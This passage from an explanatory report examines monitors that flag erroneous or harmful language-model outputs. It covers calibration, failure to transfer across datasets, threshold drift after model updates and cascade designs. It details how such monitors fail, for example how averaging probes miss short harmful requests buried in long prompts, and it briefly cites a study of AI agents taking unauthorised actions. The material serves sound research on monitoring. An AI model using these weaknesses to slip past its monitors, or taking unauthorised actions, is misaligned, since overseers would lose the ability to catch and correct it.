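The percentage in a leaf depends on the error rate in the training data. In the invented training data, half of the 200 answers were wrong. The highest-risk leaf held 54 of the 100 wrong answers and 6 of the 100 correct ones, so its risk was 90%. If only 2% of 10,000 new answers are wrong, the same leaf receives 108 wrong answers and 588 correct ones, and its risk is 15.5%. The risk in the two leaves marked 60% drops to 3%. A developer who knows the new error rate can correct the percentages this way, as long as wrong and correct answers still fall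 into the leaves in the same proportions.

Small leaves also give unreliable risk estimates. If a leaf holds eight training answers and all are wrong, the tree's estimated risk is 100%, but a true risk of 69% would produce eight errors out of eight about 5% of the time. The estimate is also biased towards certainty, because the software chose the split that made the leaf look pure. A common correction, Laplace smoothing, adds one imaginary wrong answer and one imaginary correct one, which lowers the estimate to 90%.

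Developers can also re-estimate each leaf's error rate on fresh labelled answers, but they need many answers when errors are rare. A sample of 2,000 answers with a 2% error rate contains 40 errors, or an average of five per leaf in a tree with eight leaves. If a leaf has 5 errors among 250 answers, its true error rate could be from about 0.7% to 4.6%.

A continuous score isn't necessarily a reliable probability. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes were imperfectly calibrated, so they measured uncertainty by how far a score was from the probe's median rather than from 0.5.

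An operator needs reliable probabilities to weigh the costs of different mistakes. For a monitor of customer-service replies, *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) assumes that a missed error costs $50 and a false alarm costs $0.42, for about 30 seconds of staff time. At those costs, an answer is worth flagging if its risk of error is above about 0.8%. Answers in the corrected 3% leaves are therefore worth flagging, even though 3% looks harmless. If a false alarm cost $10, the break-even risk would be about 17%, and no leaf in the invented tree would be worth flagging. A continuous score might still identify a smaller group of answers with a risk above 17%.

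### From one dataset to another

Researchers usually test a monitor on answers from the same dataset it was trained on. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) also tested monitors on a different dataset. They used logistic regression and a random forest on hidden states, a classifier on SAE features, and two published methods, SAPLMA and ReDeEP. SAPLMA is a small neural network that reads hidden states. ReDeEP combines attention to the source document with a measure of how much the model draws on its stored knowledge.

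The main dataset was RAGTruth, which contains human-labelled answers, news summaries and business descriptions written from structured data. For the reading-comprehension questions in SQuAD, Llama 3 70B compared each answer with a reference. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 2 7B's responses after training or tuning on RAGTruth.

| Classifier | Tested on RAGTruth | Tested on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.514 |
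| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.503 |
| SAE classifier | 0.711 | 0.485 |
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | 0.552 |
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.516 |

Every method fell close to chance on SQuAD. Training on SQuAD and testing on RAGTruth gave 0.448 for logistic regression and 0.484 for the forest. The same two classifiers reached 0.686 and 0.658 when trained and tested on SQuAD, so its hidden states contained a usable signal. ReDeEP had a similar problem on a third dataset, Dolly, with Llama 3 8B. Its AUROC was 0.622 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.501 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

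Part of the high performance on RAGTruth came from using the type of task as a shortcut. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of the business descriptions, 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues built a classifier that flags every business description and nothing else. It reached an AUROC of 0.712, compared with published results of 0.704 for SAPLMA and 0.733 for one version of ReDeEP.

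This naive classifier is a decision tree with one test. On SQuAD, which has no business descriptions, it would give every answer the same score. Anyone who read the test would see this weakness. A classifier on hidden states could easily use the same shortcut, since logistic regression identified the business-description prompts from hidden states with an AUROC of 1.0, but the shortcut would be much harder to see.

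But the results for logistic regression and the forest may exaggerate the failure. Their published AUROC is usually identical or nearly identical to their recall, as it would be if the AUROC were computed from yes/no verdicts and recall were averaged over the two classes. In that case, a badly placed threshold could produce an AUROC near 0.5 even if the ranking were still partly useful. SAPLMA and ReDeEP also score near chance without showing this pattern, so thresholds probably don't explain the whole drop. A bad threshold would be easier to fix, because choosing a new one takes far fewer labelled answers than retraining a monitor. The two datasets also use different labelling rules, which may have lowered the scores.

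### Signals that depend on the skill

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for poor transfer. They trained linear probes on four language models and ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics and film review sentiment. For most datasets, software labelled each answer by comparing it with a reference answer.

When tested on the dataset they were trained on, the probes worked best on the hidden state at the tokens that give the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral 7B Instruct on TriviaQA, a probe there had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the response. On other datasets, the probes rarely beat using the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens, a baseline that needs no training.

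The exceptions were mostly between tasks that require a similar skill, such as two datasets of factual recall or two of common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues conclude that language models have several skill-specific signals of truth instead of one universal signal. Even these results overstate how well the probes would transfer in practice, because the researchers counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, reasoning that a reversed signal is still a signal. A monitor with a reversed signal would mostly flag correct answers.

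The simple logit baseline performed well, which is mildly encouraging for trees that use output signals, because a logit or a margin is defined the same way in every task. But these signals may be more informative in some tasks than in others. For the same Mistral model, the lowest answer logit had an AUROC of 0.75 on TriviaQA, 0.71 on mathematics and 0.53 on Winobias, a test of gender bias. A tree that relied on this logit could work well on trivia and be almost useless on Winobias.

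### Do simpler classifiers transfer better?

Even a small tree can exploit shortcuts in a dataset, because shortcuts are often simple. A tree with one test is enough to exploit the difference between RAGTruth's tasks. Having fewer adjustable numbers therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier will transfer better, although it does reduce its capacity to memorise the quirks of one dataset.

Dubanowska and colleagues also trained classifiers on one RAGTruth task and tested them on another, which gives six combinations. On Llama 2 7B, the average AUROC across them is 0.515 for logistic regression, 0.509 for the random forest and 0.552 for SAPLMA. On Llama 3 8B, it is 0.530 for logistic regression and 0.550 for the random forest. These small differences do not favour the simpler classifiers. The study did not test a short decision tree on its own.

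How a monitor summarises a text can matter more than how complex the monitor is. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts but also tested them on long ones, some with hundreds of thousands of tokens.

A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in long ones, where a short harmful request barely changes the average. A more complex attention probe still missed 88% of the long ones. Probes that used the highest-scoring tokens caught almost all of them, but one flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, because a longer text has more chances to contain a high score. GateWatch's tests of whether a feature fires anywhere could produce false alarms for the same reason.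 Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that uses the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. A developer could give a tree the same kind of summary as input.

### After an update to the language model

An update to the language model can make a fixed threshold wrong even if the signal is as informative as before. Suppose the new version's margin is 0.1 higher on every answer. The ranking of answers by margin stays the same, but a tree with a threshold of 0.2 now passes the answers whose margins used to lie between 0.1 and 0.2. Real changes are less uniform, and HALT loses accuracy with another model's log-probabilities, which suggests that such changes can be serious.

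The monitored model's error rate may change too. On RAGTruth's question-answering task, Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 52% of answers and GPT-4 in 4%. If a monitor caught 80% of errors with a 10% false-alarm rate on both models, 89% of its flags would be correct on Llama 2 and 26% on GPT-4.

After a model update, an operator with a continuous score can quickly reset the threshold so that the monitor flags the same share of answers as before. This needs no labels, but more of the flags will be false if the new model makes fewer errors. With a small tree, changing the alarm threshold alone usually can't produce a chosen share, though a developer can adjust the threshold on the margin inside the tree. Monitors that read hidden states may need full retraining, since an update can change what the coordinates represent. In every case, the developer needs some newly labelled answers to measure how well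 the monitor still works.

### The cost of each signal

The language model already produces token probabilities and hidden states when it answers, so a monitor can read them with little extra computation. Checking consistency across three answers requires two extra generations for each answer monitored. For the 10,000 answers above, that is 20,000 extra generations, or 125 for each of the 160 errors caught.

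Extracting HADEMIF's signals took as long as a LoRA update, but Zhou and colleagues say it would take negligible time if consistency were left out. Updating the tree and the MLP took 0.9% as long as updating the language model.

Running a separate language model as a monitor also slows the system down. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) compared probes inside Llama 3.2 3B with the common practice of running a separate guard model first. Even with the smallest guard model (780 million parameters), the whole system ran less than half as fast as it did with the slowest type of probe. GateWatch's rules, which also read the model's internals, add similarly little overhead.

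A decision tree can use less compute than a weighted sum or an MLP because it doesn't need every signal for every answer. Suppose a monitor flags an answer only if the margin is narrow and the repeated answers disagree. If the tree tests the margin first, the language model has to generate extra answers only when the margin is narrow. If that happens for 10% of answers, the consistency signal takes 90% less compute.

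### What developers say they deploy

The best-documented monitors at large AI companies use probes and language models. These monitors screen for misuse rather than factual errors, so they are better evidence about engineering choices than about hallucination detection.

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google DeepMind has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. They compared linear probes, MLPs, several attention-based designs and prompted language models, but no decision tree. They chose thresholds in a way that reflects how rare attacks are, and their error measure gives false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. Their selected probe had an error of 2.64% by this measure, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

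*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a system that screens all exchanges with a linear probe and passes suspicious ones to a combination of a probe and a language-model classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial where its verdicts did not affect users. An operator can reach a rate this low with a continuous score by raising the threshold. A tree would need a leaf that almost no harmless exchange reaches, and its developer would need thousands of harmless examples to confirm that it had one.

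It is less clear whether OpenAI uses tree-based monitors. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide which cases its slower Safety Reasoner should assess. The paper's summary does not specify the type of classifier, so they could include trees. Companies may also use tree-based monitors without publishing the details.

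### A cheap monitor before a stronger one

Google DeepMind and Anthropic recommend a two-stage design, or cascade, in which a monitor that needs little computation screens everything and a stronger classifier checks only some cases. A small tree is better suited to the first stage of a cascade than to working alone, because its false alarms use some extra computation but do not reach a user or reviewer.

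With its looser threshold, the invented tree sends 3,120 of the 10,000 answers to the stronger classifier, including 180 of the 200 errors. Suppose that classifier catches 90% of the errors it receives and raises false alarms on 2% of the correct answers. The cascade then catches 162 errors with about 59 false alarms, so 73% of its final flags are right, compared with only 6% of the flags from the tree alone. This calculation assumes that the correct answers the tree flags are no harder for the stronger classifier than other correct answers. The cascade misses the 20 errors that the tree passes, so a developer should set the tree's threshold to miss few errors, even if the tree then escalates many correct answers.

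The measured savings are large, but they don't all come from the cascade itself:

- Kramár and colleagues accept the probe's verdict when its score is very high or very low and send the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. One such cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges were wide.
- Cunningham and colleagues first used a small language model to screen all exchanges and escalated about 10% of them. This system was 5.4 times cheaper than their earlier single classifier, but a newer version of the stronger classifier accounted for a factor of 3. Screening with a linear probe instead raised the total saving to more than 40 times.
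- McKenzie and colleagues matched a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B classifier while running it on only the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain. Their cascades did not improve on the best language model they tested.

Readable rules can also do the screening. *StepShield* (2026), a study of AI agents that take unauthorised actions, uses fixed text patterns to judge each step and sends the uncertain 25.8% to a language model, which cuts monitoring costs by 74.2%. The escalated share hardly changed when the proportion of harmful steps varied from 1% to 20%. Costs are therefore predictable, but when only 1% of all steps are harmful, at least 96% of the escalated steps are harmless.

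A tree that needs a consistency score for every answer makes a poor filter. The two extra generations needed for the score may cost more than asking a language model to check the answer once. If so, the operator would save money by running that check on every answer instead.

Cascades do not reliably improve accuracy either. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) tested them on general classification tasks and found that most were no more accurate than the better of their two classifiers. In one case, the first classifier was 59.7% accurate alone and the stronger one 73.3%. The cascade was 73.2% accurate but sent 95% of cases to the stronger classifier, so it saved almost nothing compared with using that classifier for every case.

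The savings can also disappear over time. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), which studies cascades that answer queries, warns that a cheap stage can end up costing more than it saves if it gradually resolves fewer cases on its own. This could happen to a monitor if an update narrows the language model's margins and pushes more answers past the tree's threshold. An operator can detect the change without labels by tracking the share of answers that the tree escalates.
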